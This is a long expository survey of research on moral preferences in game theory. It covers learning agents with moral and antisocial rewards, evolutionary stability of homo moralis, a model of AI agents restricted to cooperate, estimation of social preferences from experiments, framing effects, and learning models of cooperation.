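In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used the same payoffs and a similar selection rule, but gave the agents different rewards. They included the selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents from their earlier work, along with four antisocial opposites:

- The anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the two players' total points.
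- The malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting on someone who has just cooperated.
- The inequality agent wants the two payoffs to be as unequal as possible.
- The aggressive agent gets 5 for every defection.

Each of nine populations had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. The researchers trained every population for 30,000 episodes and repeated this 20 times. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and both learned from the agent's own type of reward.

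Cooperation reached about 70% in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority and about 60% in the one with a deontological majority. It was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority. Much of this follows from the mix of agents, because in each of the three most cooperative populations, ten of the 16 agents were utilitarian, deontological or kind, and all three types learned to cooperate almost all the time.

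The deontological agents scored the fewest points because they chose partners who exploited them. They were penalized for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, but not against one who had just defected, so they mostly picked the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents. Agents made a random move 5% of the time, so a trained deontological agent defected by accident in about 2.5% of games. With a penalty of 5, it avoided an average loss of 0.125 per game by picking a recent defector over a recent cooperator.

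An agent would have no reason to prefer defectors if it never made mistakes, or if it gave a small weight to its own points. Playing with a cooperator earns about 2 points more than mutual defection, so a weight of just over 0.06 would make that gain larger than the expected penalty.

Partner choice did little to stop the selfish agents from exploiting others. When they were the majority, most other types picked them about as often as anyone else. The kindness agent, for example, can earn its reward with any partner, so it gains nothing by avoiding defectors. Exploitation stayed common in this population, although selfish agents in the earlier experiment had learned to cooperate with each other. One likely reason is that the selfish agents now had partners who would cooperate whatever they did.

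A selfish agent cooperated most, about 40% of the time, when equality agents were the majority. With a utilitarian majority, its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Equality agents were not especially cooperative, but they do best by matching the move they expect from their partner. A selfish agent could therefore benefit from having cooperated last time, whereas utilitarian agents would cooperate with it anyway.

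In general, selfish and antisocial agents earned more points than moral ones. But the researchers kept the mix of types fixed, so an agent that earned little stayed in the population and kept its values. Testing whether such an agent would eventually disappear would require an evolutionary model.

### How evolution tests a preference

Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, people choose the actions that maximise their utility, and these actions determine their material payoffs. Preferences that bring higher material payoffs then become more common, through inheritance or imitation. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, the few people with any other preference earn less. Feeling good about cooperating does not help a preference spread unless it also leads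 to higher material payoffs.

Selfish people maximise their own points, so it may seem that they must always win. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives a counterexample in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y gets

(10 − y/2)x − x².

Two selfish people each choose a fishing effort of 4 and get a payoff of 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, that person subtracts half of the other's payoff from their own when deciding how much to fish. When each knows the other's preferences, the spiteful person fishes more (4.52) and the selfish person responds by fishing less (3.87). The spiteful person gets 16.02 and the selfish person 14.98, so rare spiteful people do better than the selfish majority.

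This advantage depends on the selfish person knowing the other person's preferences. If preferences are hidden and spiteful people are rare, selfish people keep choosing 4. A spiteful person then chooses 4.5 and gets only 15.75. Hidden preferences cannot influence how others behave, so a moral preference that is hidden needs some other advantage to survive.

### Homo moralis and meeting one's own kind

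Agents gain such an advantage when they meet their own type more often than chance. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ. σ is the probability that an agent of a given type meets that type, minus the probability that an agent of another type meets it. At σ = 0 agents meet at random, and at σ = 1 they meet only their own type.

Alger and Weibull prove that homo moralis is evolutionarily stable when its degree of morality k equals σ. Suppose everyone plays x, and a few newcomers play y. The newcomers meet one another with probability σ and the residents otherwise, so on average they earn

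(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y).

This is the utility of a homo moralis with k = σ. Residents with this utility already play the strategy that maximises it, and newcomers who play any other strategy earn less. The proof requires that the residents' best reply to their own strategy is unique. It does not rule out other types that behave in the same way, because they earn as much as the residents.

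For example, if couples form at random and each child takes its values from one parent at random, σ = 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. The table shows what newcomers earn in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game when the residents are homo moralis with k = 1/2 and can randomise.

| | Average points at σ = 1/2 | Average points at σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (cooperate with probability 2/3) | 2.56 | 2.56 |
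| Rare newcomers who always cooperate | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Rare newcomers who always defect | 2.33 | 3.67 |

When siblings play each other, defectors earn less than the residents because half of them face another defector. When people meet at random, defectors nearly always face a resident and earn far more. The stable degree of morality is then zero, which agrees with earlier models in which hidden preferences and random matching also favoured selfishness.

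The index can be positive outside families too. If business schools teach different values and 30% of graduates go into business with a former schoolmate, σ is 0.3. The same person may often meet people who share their values at home but rarely in a market, so Alger and Weibull expect people to be more moral in some settings than in others.

In the sibling example, two altruists who value each other's points half as much as their own also have an equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 2/3, so the result does not show that evolution favors Kantian morality over altruism. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, prove a more general version of this point. They also find a loophole in the definition of stability. The definition requires residents to earn more than newcomers in every equilibrium, so any type satisfies it when no equilibrium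 exists.

Akdeniz and colleagues consider two ways to close the loophole by letting players randomise. Under the first, every equilibrium between moralists is also an equilibrium between altruists. Under the second, moralists can behave differently from altruists, but altruists can then invade. The objection doesn't weaken the case for some concern beyond self-interest when agents meet others of their own type, but it does weaken the case for the particular form that Alger and Weibull propose.

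### An AI that can only cooperate

When matching is random and preferences are hidden, people who want to cooperate could instead try to prove it by giving up the option to defect. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies what would happen if AI agents made this possible. In the model, people meet at random and each chooses one of two AIs to act for them. The restricted AI can only cooperate, while the free AI can also defect. Each person sees which AI the other chose before the game begins.

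Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra utility b from mutual cooperation. Nobody can tell who is which. In Ao and Wu's example, the payoffs are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Since b is 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator, more than the 5 from exploiting someone. Without the restricted AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they expect at least half of the others to do so. If they make up less than half of the population, everyone defects and gets 1 point.

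The restricted AI lets conditional cooperators cooperate when there are fewer of them. Let x be their share of the population, and suppose nobody uses the restricted AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 in utility when meeting another conditional cooperator, who sees the restriction and cooperates too. When meeting a selfish person, the adopter loses 1. Adopting is therefore worthwhile if

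5x > 1 − x, that is, if x > 1/6.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt the restricted AI. Those with the free AI already cooperate with anyone who has the restricted one, so the benefit of adopting it falls as more people do. Selfish people never adopt it, because it would stop them from defecting. The next table, calculated from Ao and Wu's formulas, shows how the two groups fare.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the restricted AI | Average points of conditional cooperators | Average points of selfish people |
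|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

At 40%, the restricted AI makes both groups better off than they would be if everyone defected, but selfish people gain much more because they can exploit its users. Material payoff decides which preferences spread, so conditional cooperators become less common. With fewer of them, the restricted AI is less useful and fewer people choose it. The process stops when conditional cooperators are one-sixth of the population. By then nobody uses the restricted AI, and everyone defects again.

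Without the restricted AI, selection could not have pushed the share of conditional cooperators below one-half, because below that level they defect like everyone else and earn the same. The restricted AI therefore leaves fewer people who want to cooperate than there would have been without it. A stronger desire to cooperate makes the final share even smaller, because people who value mutual cooperation more keep using the restricted AI even when fewer partners will reciprocate. With these payoffs, the final share is 1/(3 + b), or one-tenth if b is 7.

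The model assumes that preferences change only according to points earned in this game. It leaves out upbringing, laws and anything else that might sustain cooperative values, and it gives no timescale for the decline. If people's values change more slowly than AI products do, the market could look very different before the effect becomes noticeable.

### Hidden restrictions, leaks and refusals

Ao and Wu then relax their assumptions one at a time. Suppose each person sees the other's AI only with probability ρ. An unseen restriction cannot persuade the other person to cooperate, so the restricted AI is less attractive. In the example, people stop using it when the share of conditional cooperators falls to 1/(6ρ), provided that ρ is above 1/3. If people see the other's AI half the time, the share stops falling at one-third instead of one-sixth. Lower visibility reduces cooperation at first,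 but it also reduces exploitation, so more conditional cooperators remain.

A leaky restriction has the opposite effect. Suppose the restricted AI fails to bind its user 20% of the time, and others know this but cannot tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with its users because the users are likely enough to cooperate. But the users can sometimes defect, which protects them from some exploitation and lets them exploit others. The AI therefore stays attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to one-seventh. Ao and Wu prove this only for small failure rates, below one-third in this example.

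The third change lets people refuse to play after seeing the other person's AI. If either refuses, both get a payoff o, which is better than being exploited but worse than mutual cooperation. If everyone uses the restricted AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't, even selfish people prefer the restricted AI, because the free AI would leave them with o instead of 3 points. Everyone then earns the same, so conditional cooperators no longer decline.

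However, the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. Suppose o is 0.5 and 10% of people are conditional cooperators. In one equilibrium, all the conditional cooperators use the restricted AI and refuse to play with anyone who has the free one, while selfish people use the free AI and defect on one another. Conditional cooperators average 0.75 points, because they refuse nine out of ten partners, and selfish people average 0.95. Without the right to refuse, nobody would use the restricted AI at this share of conditional cooperators and both groups would earn 1, so refusal can also deepen the decline. Conditional cooperators do not earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium.

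### What each protection requires people to know

The protections against exploitation differ in how much they require an agent to know about its partner.

| Protection | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partner choice | Recent moves of all possible partners | A punisher looks like a defector |
| Assortment | None about the individual partner | Fails if people start to meet at random |
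| Refusal | The restriction on the partner's AI | People may settle on an equilibrium that favours the selfish |
| Conditional rule, repeated game | This partner's earlier moves | No protection in the first round |
| Conditional rule, single round | The partner's preferences or program | Fails if these are hidden |

Some of this information takes effort to acquire. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society of language-model agents that could hunt together, share food and rob one another. Some agents cared about everyone, some only about those who shared their moral concern, some only about their family, and some only about themselves. Children inherited their parents' type. In some settings agents could see one another's types, and in others they had to infer them from behaviour.

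In 20 runs of a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, agents that cared about everyone or about those who reciprocated survived most consistently, and selfish agents did badly. Which type did best changed with how demanding it was to judge others' morality. The selfish agents' failure is weak evidence about exploitation, because newborns usually needed food from their parents to survive and the researchers defined selfish agents as parents who gave none.

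In a single round, agents that follow conditional rules can avoid exploitation only if they can recognise whom they are facing. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt showed in 1998 that conditional cooperators cannot survive random matching when preferences are hidden, because they cannot treat selfish partners differently. Software may be easier to inspect than people. As Ao and Wu note, Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

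The restricted AI could instead cooperate only with AIs that follow the same rule and defect on all others. Its users would get 3 points from one another and at least 1 from everyone else, while someone who switched to the free AI would get only 1 from those users. Selfish people would therefore want the restricted AI too, and they could no longer exploit its users. But everyone would need a reliable way to check the other AI's rule, because an AI that falsely claimed to follow it could still exploit the rest.

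If neither preferences nor programs are visible, partner choice can still separate the types under some conditions. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, study people who can leave their partner whenever they and someone else would both prefer to pair up. They find that people who maximise the pair's total payoff are vulnerable because they will accept a very unequal split. Two other types do well when preferences are visible. One puts efficient cooperation first and its own payoff second. The other, which Wang and Wu call parochial, values only interactions with its own type and tries to maximise the total payoff within them.

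Only the parochial type keeps its advantage when preferences are hidden. A person of the first type may hesitate to leave a bad partner because they cannot be sure who will accept their offer, and they could end up with someone worse. A parochial person faces the same uncertainty but gets nothing from other types anyway, so they lose nothing by trying again. In every stable outcome, parochial people therefore pair with one another and cooperate efficiently. They avoid exploitation by excluding all outsiders, including those who would have cooperated.

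## Estimating moral preferences from people's choices

Evolutionary models suggest which moral preferences could survive, but they can't show which ones people have. To estimate people's preferences, economists assume a utility function, such as one representing altruism or homo moralis preferences, and find the weights that best explain choices in experiments. This method, called structural estimation, is difficult because different motives often lead to the same choice.

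### Separating two motives

Suppose two strangers are randomly assigned to be decider and recipient. The decider can leave both with 30 points, or take 10 and give the recipient 90. With the second option, the decider loses 20 points and the recipient gains 60, so an altruist chooses it when their weight on the recipient's payoff is above 1/3. A homo moralis imagines everyone choosing as they do. If everyone chose the second option, they would lose 20 points as decider and gain 60 as recipient, so they choose it when k, the weight they put on this imagined case, is above 1/3.

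Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the two thresholds always move together. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) points out that choices of this kind cannot distinguish altruism from universalising. Choices in a game where both players act can distinguish them.

In a trust game, the first player either leaves both players with 30 points or invests. If the first player invests, the second either gives back, so that each gets R, or keeps, taking 90 and leaving the first player 10. Suppose someone expects nobody to invest and everyone to keep, but would give back themselves. If this person is an altruist, they invest when the weight they put on the other player's points is above 1/3. R makes no difference, because they are sure the other player will keep.

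A homo moralis imagines a world in which everyone invests and gives back, and there R matters. Adding up the two equally likely roles, investing lowers this person's actual payoff from 60 to 40 and raises the imagined one from 60 to 2R. They invest when

(1 − k) × 40 + k × 2R > 60, that is, when k > 10/(R − 20).

The threshold is 1/3 when R is 50 and 1/5 when R is 70.

| Weight | Altruist: R = 50, R = 70 | Homo moralis: R = 50, R = 70 |
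|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No, no | No, no |
| 0.25 | No, no | No, invests |
| 0.4 | Invests, invests | Invests, invests |

Only the middle row separates the motives, and even there the conclusion depends on what the person expects others to do. A selfish player who thinks 40% of people give back would also invest only when R is 70, because investing then brings 34 points on average, compared with 26 when R is 50. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they expect or make an assumption about it.

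### Allowing for mistakes

No formula fits all of a person's choices, so the model also needs random error. The usual assumption is that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(utility/μ),

where μ measures the noise. When μ is small, people nearly always choose the option with the highest utility. When it is large, they choose almost at random.

Suppose the person in the example declines to invest when R is 50 and invests when R is 70. With k = 0.25, each choice gives 5 more points of utility than its alternative. If μ is also 5, each has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and the two together have a probability of 0.53. An altruist would invest with the same probability p in both games, whatever the weight on altruism, so the probability of this pattern would be p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Universalising therefore explains the two choices better than altruism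 does.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the weight that makes the observed choices most probable, here about k = 0.27. Two choices are far too few for a reliable estimate, so an experiment needs many games with different payoffs.

### An experiment with 18 games

Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people at Tilburg University play six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games, all with neutral labels. Each participant said what they would do in both roles at every decision point, and then how likely they thought others were to make each choice. Participants were paid for their choices in one game and for the accuracy of their beliefs in another, both drawn at random at the end. They earned €18.80 on average. Lu and colleagues later used the same three kinds of game to test language models.

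In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, 30% of participants cooperated when moving first, 31% after the other player cooperated, and 6% after the other player defected. Participants had expected rates of 33%, 28% and 11%. Lu and colleagues built these expected rates, not the actual ones, into their training examples.

Two of the trust games had the payoffs in the example above. When R rose from 50 to 70, the share of participants who invested rose from 18% to 46%. Participants also expected more people to give back, 31% instead of 19%, so the rise in investment alone is not evidence of universalising.

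Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted a utility function that combines a player's own payoff with three weights: envy (α) for being behind, guilt (β) for being ahead, and universalising (k). They estimated these weights for each person, for the whole group, and for two or three types of people. The estimation also determined who belonged to which type. The main results leave out 24 participants whose individual estimates were implausibly large, but including them changes little.

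| Model | Share of participants | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Universalising (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Every type puts positive weight on universalising, and none is purely selfish. People differ much more in guilt. In the two-type model, the type without guilt always defected in 84% of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 40% for the other type.

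A weight of 0.10 on universalising is too small to produce cooperation on its own in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where a homo moralis needs at least 1/3. But it can be enough when combined with guilt. For the larger type in the two-type model, defecting against a cooperator has a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.35 × 5 = 2.85, slightly less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Without universalising, the utility would be 3.25, and this person would defect. They would still defect against a defector, so two such people would be in a Stag Hunt.

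### How much universalising adds

Adding the universalising weight k improves the fit. With three types, it lowers the score from 4,606 to 4,532 on a standard measure that penalises extra weights, where lower is better. The improvement is statistically solid but small for any one choice. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to people's actual choices, about 2,000 in all, rises from 32.5% to 33.2%.

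Van Leeuwen and Alger also tested out-of-sample prediction by fitting the weights to 17 games and predicting choices in the remaining one. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Guessing would be correct 20.8% of the time. Reciprocity here means that envy and guilt may depend on whether the other player has behaved well.

| Utility | Separate weights for each person | Three types | Two types | One type |
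|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 48.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Envy and guilt | 55.2 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| Envy, guilt and universalising | 55.5 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| Envy, guilt and reciprocity | 59.1 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 45.1 |
| All of these | 58.8 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 48.1 |

Adding universalising to a model with envy and guilt improves prediction by only 0.3 percentage points when each person has their own weights, and not at all once the model includes reciprocity. It helps more when everyone must share the same weights, but pure self-interest then predicts slightly better than any alternative. When van Leeuwen and Alger chose the best combination of motives for each person, adjusting for the number of weights, the best model included guilt for 77 of 112 people and universalising for 21.

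The estimates also depend on what else is in the model. Leaving out universalising lowers the estimate of envy for the whole group from 0.16 to 0.06. Envy discourages a first player from investing and universalising encourages it, so a higher weight on one can offset a higher weight on the other. If the model assumes that people are risk-averse, valuing extra money less the more they have, the estimate of k doubles to 0.20 and guilt falls to about zero. This version fits better, and with it, universalising substantially improves prediction in the models with one or two types. The evidence that people universalise to some degree is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they do so.

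*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) uses the same data to study more closely why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game. It shows that, in its model, people reject positive offers only if they are spiteful, meaning that they want the other person to have less. Moral concern then makes spiteful people reject higher offers than they otherwise would.

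Van Leeuwen and Alger's formula shows how morality could have this effect. In their most unequal game, accepting gives the responder 15 points and the proposer 85, while rejecting leaves both with 10. A responder who would themselves offer an equal split rejects the unequal offer when 70α > 5(1 − k). If everyone acted like this person, nobody would make an unequal offer, so universalising gives them no reason to accept one and only reduces the weight they put on the 5 points they lose by rejecting. The envy α needed for rejection therefore falls from 0.07 at k = 0 to 0.04 at k = 0.5.

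*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* appeared in a journal in 2024, and other researchers have applied its approach to animals. *Kantian Morality in Non Human Primates* reports suggestive evidence of universalising in squirrel monkeys. In two great ape datasets, however, universalising and envy varied together across the games, so the researchers could not estimate k. Those games, like the choice between 30 points each and a 10–90 split, had payoffs that could not separate the two motives.

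### Six utilities compared

The results of an older experiment are less favourable to universalising. *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared six utility functions using the choices and beliefs of 96 students in Zurich. Each student played a single game with payoffs T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5. When moving second, 47% defected whatever the first player did, 38% copied the first player, 9% cooperated whatever the first player did and 6% did the opposite.

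The researchers sorted the students into these four groups, let the weights differ between groups, and counted how many students' behaviour each utility could explain. A utility that permits almost any behaviour would do well on this count, so they also calculated a score that subtracts the share of possible behaviour that the utility permits. The last column comes from a separate estimation with random error, and lower values in that column are better.

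| Utility | Weights | Students explained | Score | Penalised fit with random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Altruism | 1 | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Homo moralis | 1 | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Altruism that depends on who is ahead | 2 | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| The same, with reciprocity | 3 | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |

Homo moralis has the best score but comes fourth in the last column. With the same weights for all students, the best estimate of k was 0. The researchers also grouped students by some of the choices that the utilities were supposed to explain, which helped all the utilities.

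The payoffs were unfavourable to homo moralis. Two players get 60 points between them if both cooperate and 55 if one exploits the other, so universal cooperation brings little extra. By Miettinen and colleagues' formula, a homo moralis returns cooperation only if

5k ≥ 20(1 − k), that is, if k is at least 0.8.

This is eight times van Leeuwen and Alger's estimate. The Homo moralis model had to explain conditional cooperation without guilt, whereas van Leeuwen and Alger's model let people be motivated by both guilt and universalising. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Universalising by itself explains cooperation poorly, at least with these payoffs, but it may still be one of several motives.

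Miettinen and colleagues also found that students' beliefs varied with their behaviour. Students who copied the first player expected 67% of others to return cooperation, while those who always defected expected 35%. A model that gave everyone the same, correct beliefs would wrongly attribute some of the difference in behaviour to preferences.

### Changing which option is called right

The estimates so far assume that people care about payoffs, whether actual or imagined. *Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018) challenged this assumption by keeping the payoffs the same and changing how the choices were described.

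In the main game, one person chooses between two ways of paying themselves and two other people, who make no decisions. The equal option gives all three 13 cents. The efficient option gives the chooser 15 cents, the second person 23 and the third 13. One version of the instructions calls the equal option "nice" and the other calls the efficient option "nice". Participants also played a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the results of the first study, which had 498 participants.

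| Option called nice | Chose the equal option | Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, among those who chose equal | The same, among those who chose efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 47.2% | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| Efficient | 5.6% | 14.5% | 36.3% |

The description changed who chose each option as well as how many people chose it. Cooperators favoured whichever option was described as nice, whether it was the equal one or the efficient one. If people cooperate because they dislike inequality, cooperators should prefer the equal option under both descriptions, and if they care about total welfare, the efficient one. Universalising doesn't explain the switch either, because someone equally likely to be any of the three people would get 17 cents on average if everyone chose the efficient option and 13 if everyone chose the equal one, whatever the options are called.

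Very few people chose the equal option in the second row, so the evidence for that part of the reversal is statistically weak. But Capraro and Rand found the same reversal in four studies that replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a decision about how much money to give to, or take from, a stranger. One of these studies used "fair" and "generous" instead of "nice".

Telling participants that four out of five earlier players had chosen a particular option had little effect, so the description did not work mainly by changing beliefs about what others do. The pattern also remained in another study where people had to take money to be selfish, which rules out a simple preference for doing something over doing nothing.

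The instructions explicitly told participants which choice was good, and the stakes were a few cents. Capraro and Rand gave this cue deliberately to measure its effect. Their results show that a moral description can change behaviour, though the effect may be smaller when more money is at stake. In the first study, the instructions also changed the starting amounts, so participants may have treated identical final payoffs as a gain under one description and a loss under the other. This would still be an effect of the description.

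### Preferences that depend on the description

Capraro and Rand conclude that people have a general preference for doing what they think is right, and that the situation determines what that is. A simple way to write this is

utility = value of the payoffs + b × (1 if the option seems right under this description, otherwise 0).

The formula resembles the fixed bonus for cooperating in the double game, but here the bonus can move from one option to another while the payoffs stay the same. This lets the model explain the experiment, but unlike a utility based on payoffs, it can't predict behavior in a new game until someone specifies which option people will consider right.

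One remedy is to measure moral judgements separately. Capraro and Rand asked 369 other people which option was morally right. When the instructions called the equal option nice, 77% said it was right, and when the instructions called the efficient option nice, 86% said the efficient option was right.

Even with this information, a value of b estimated in one study may not fit another. If b were fixed, changing the description would multiply the odds of choosing the equal option by the same factor in every study, because the payoffs never changed. By Capraro and Rand's figures, the factor was about 15 in the first study, between 6 and 9 in two later studies with the same labels, and 4 with the labels "fair" and "generous". Some of this variation is chance. But the value of b from the first study would have greatly overstated the effect of "fair" and "generous", so the model may need new data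 for each description as well as each game.

Gavassa Pérez (2022), in *Moral Rules and Social Preferences in Co-operation Problems*, tried to predict each person's behaviour from their own moral judgements. Participants rated, from −50 to +50, the morality of every combination of contributions to a shared pool. They also stated how much they would contribute for each amount the other player might give. Contributing a token returned 0.6 to the contributor in one version and 1.2 in the other, where even a selfish person would contribute.

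In both versions, the three best explanations of behaviour were a rule of avoiding what one considers blameworthy, inequity aversion, and concern for whoever has least. A rule of seeking praise explained behaviour only in the second version. Moral judgements collected separately from choices can therefore predict those choices, but concern about payoffs was still needed to explain behaviour. *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses* (Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez, 2024) also points to a mixture of social preferences and moral rules. Participants were more selfish when dividing losses than when dividing equivalent gains.

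These findings also affect how to interpret estimates based only on payoffs. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) argues that giving money to a stranger is not evidence of inequity aversion, because people give partly to do the right thing. Similarly, the weights that van Leeuwen and Alger found apply to games with neutral labels. If they had called one option "fair", their estimates for the same people might have been different.

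### Inferring altruism without knowing the payoffs

Researchers know the material payoffs in a laboratory game, but in other settings they may also have to infer what each person wants. A cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague may want to help or may simply like passing ingredients.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend it to agents that may care about one another's rewards. In their model, each agent maximises its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others. The weight is positive for altruists and negative for agents that want to harm others. Both the weight and each agent's own rewards are unknown.

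Villin and Dimitrakakis propose observing agents in different groups, because more than one set of rewards can generally explain the behaviour of a single fixed group. The cook's own tastes stay the same when a new colleague arrives, but an altruistic cook's behaviour changes if the colleague wants something different. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups identifies the altruism weights exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agents are at an equilibrium with random errors like those in the estimation above.

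Their preferred method first estimates how each agent behaves in each situation. It then searches for rewards and altruism weights that would make that behaviour nearly optimal. In randomly generated three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

A second test used a simulated kitchen where two of three cooks worked at a time. All three were selfish or slightly hostile. The method used their behaviour to infer what each cook wanted, and Villin and Dimitrakakis used the result to build new partners with any chosen level of altruism. The more altruistic they made a partner, the better the other cook did. With a rival method that confused the cooks' hostility with their tastes, partners designed to be kinder did not help the other cook and sometimes left it worse off.

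Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods only on simulated agents, whose behaviour they generated from the kind of utility the methods are designed to estimate. People would be harder to analyse, because the model assumes that everyone already knows what the others want and cares equally about all of them. The model also has no term for universalising or for moral descriptions, so it could misclassify someone who acts on a rule as an altruist.

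## Comparing learning models with how people play over time

The estimates in the previous section treat each choice as a sign of fixed preferences. But people who play a game many times also learn, and they usually cooperate less in later rounds. A moral concern might slow this decline, or the whole pattern might come from trial and error by people who care only about points. One test is to add a moral term to a learning model and check whether the model then matches human play better.

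### A learning rule with a drive to follow the norm

Realpe-Gómez, Vilone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dynamics and Norm Psychology Supports Human Cooperation*, added such a term to experience-weighted attraction, a standard model of how people learn in games. After each round, a player in their version compares what cooperating and defecting would have earned, whichever of the two they chose. The player carries a running total called the drive, D, which changes according to

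D(next) = (1 − α)D + I + hN.

I is the material part, the points that cooperating would have earned minus the points that defecting would have earned, averaged over the player's neighbours. N is the pull of the norm, and h is the weight on it. The player forgets a share α of the old drive each round, and cooperates next time with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βD)).

Here β is the inverse of the noise μ in the previous section, so a high β means few random choices. (α and β are not the weights on envy and guilt here.) The pull of the norm is

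N = w_c(2c − 1) + w_o × O + w_i × c × O,

where c is 1 if the player has just cooperated and 0 if they have just defected, and O is the number of neighbours who cooperated. The first term strengthens the norm for people who have followed it and weakens it for people who have broken it. The second makes the norm stronger when more neighbours follow it. The third adds to this effect, but only for players who cooperated themselves.

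Realpe-Gómez and colleagues set out to simulate an experiment in Zaragoza in which 625 people played on a 25 × 25 grid. Each person had four neighbours and chose one action for all of them. A player earned 10 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 7 for mutual cooperation (R), and 0 against a defector, whether they defected (P) or cooperated (S). In the simulations, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% over 52 rounds, much as it had among the participants. The result was the same when the simulated players were placed on a random network or changed places every round, which agrees with experiments in which the shape of the network made no difference.

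The best match came with α = 0.21, β = 0.31, h = 0.31 and w_i = 3.2. The researchers took w_c = 1 and w_o = 0.33 from earlier work and set the starting drive so that 60% would cooperate in the first round. The next table, calculated from these values, shows what is added to the drive after one round.

| Neighbours who cooperated | After cooperating: points, norm, total | After defecting: points, norm, total |
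|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.31, 0.31 | 0, −0.31, −0.31 |
| 2 | −1.50, 2.50, 1.00 | −1.50, −0.11, −1.61 |
| 4 | −3.00, 4.69, 1.69 | −3.00, 0.10, −2.90 |

People become more inclined to repeat what they just did, whether they cooperated or defected. Cooperative neighbours strengthen both tendencies, in the defectors' case because cooperators are profitable to exploit. The third term accounts for nearly all of the norm's effect on cooperators. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues justify that term on the grounds that people want to see themselves as following their group's norms, but a habit of repeating whatever has been going well could take the same form.

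The match is weak evidence for the norm. The researchers ran a few thousand simulations and picked the parameters whose results best matched the experiment, so they compared the model with the data they had used to tune it. They also noticed that several sets of parameters could easily reproduce the average level of cooperation.

They report no run with h = 0, which would have shown what selfish learners do. Assuming that every player faces the average level of cooperation, x, gives a rough estimate. A selfish player's drive then settles at −3x/0.21, and cooperation levels off at about 25% with β = 0.31 and about 35% with β = 0.12. Selfish players who choose with enough random error can therefore produce the same long-run average as players with a norm.

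Other features of the data were harder to match, including how often each individual cooperated and how people's choices depended on their own last move. The norm term helps with the second. In the selfish version of this model, a player's own last move doesn't affect the drive, so that version can't explain why recent cooperators and recent defectors react differently to the same neighbours.

### The same pattern without a norm

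That difference in reactions is called moody conditional cooperation. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours did, while people who have just defected mostly defect again, whatever their neighbours did. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) asked what kind of learning could sustain this behaviour.

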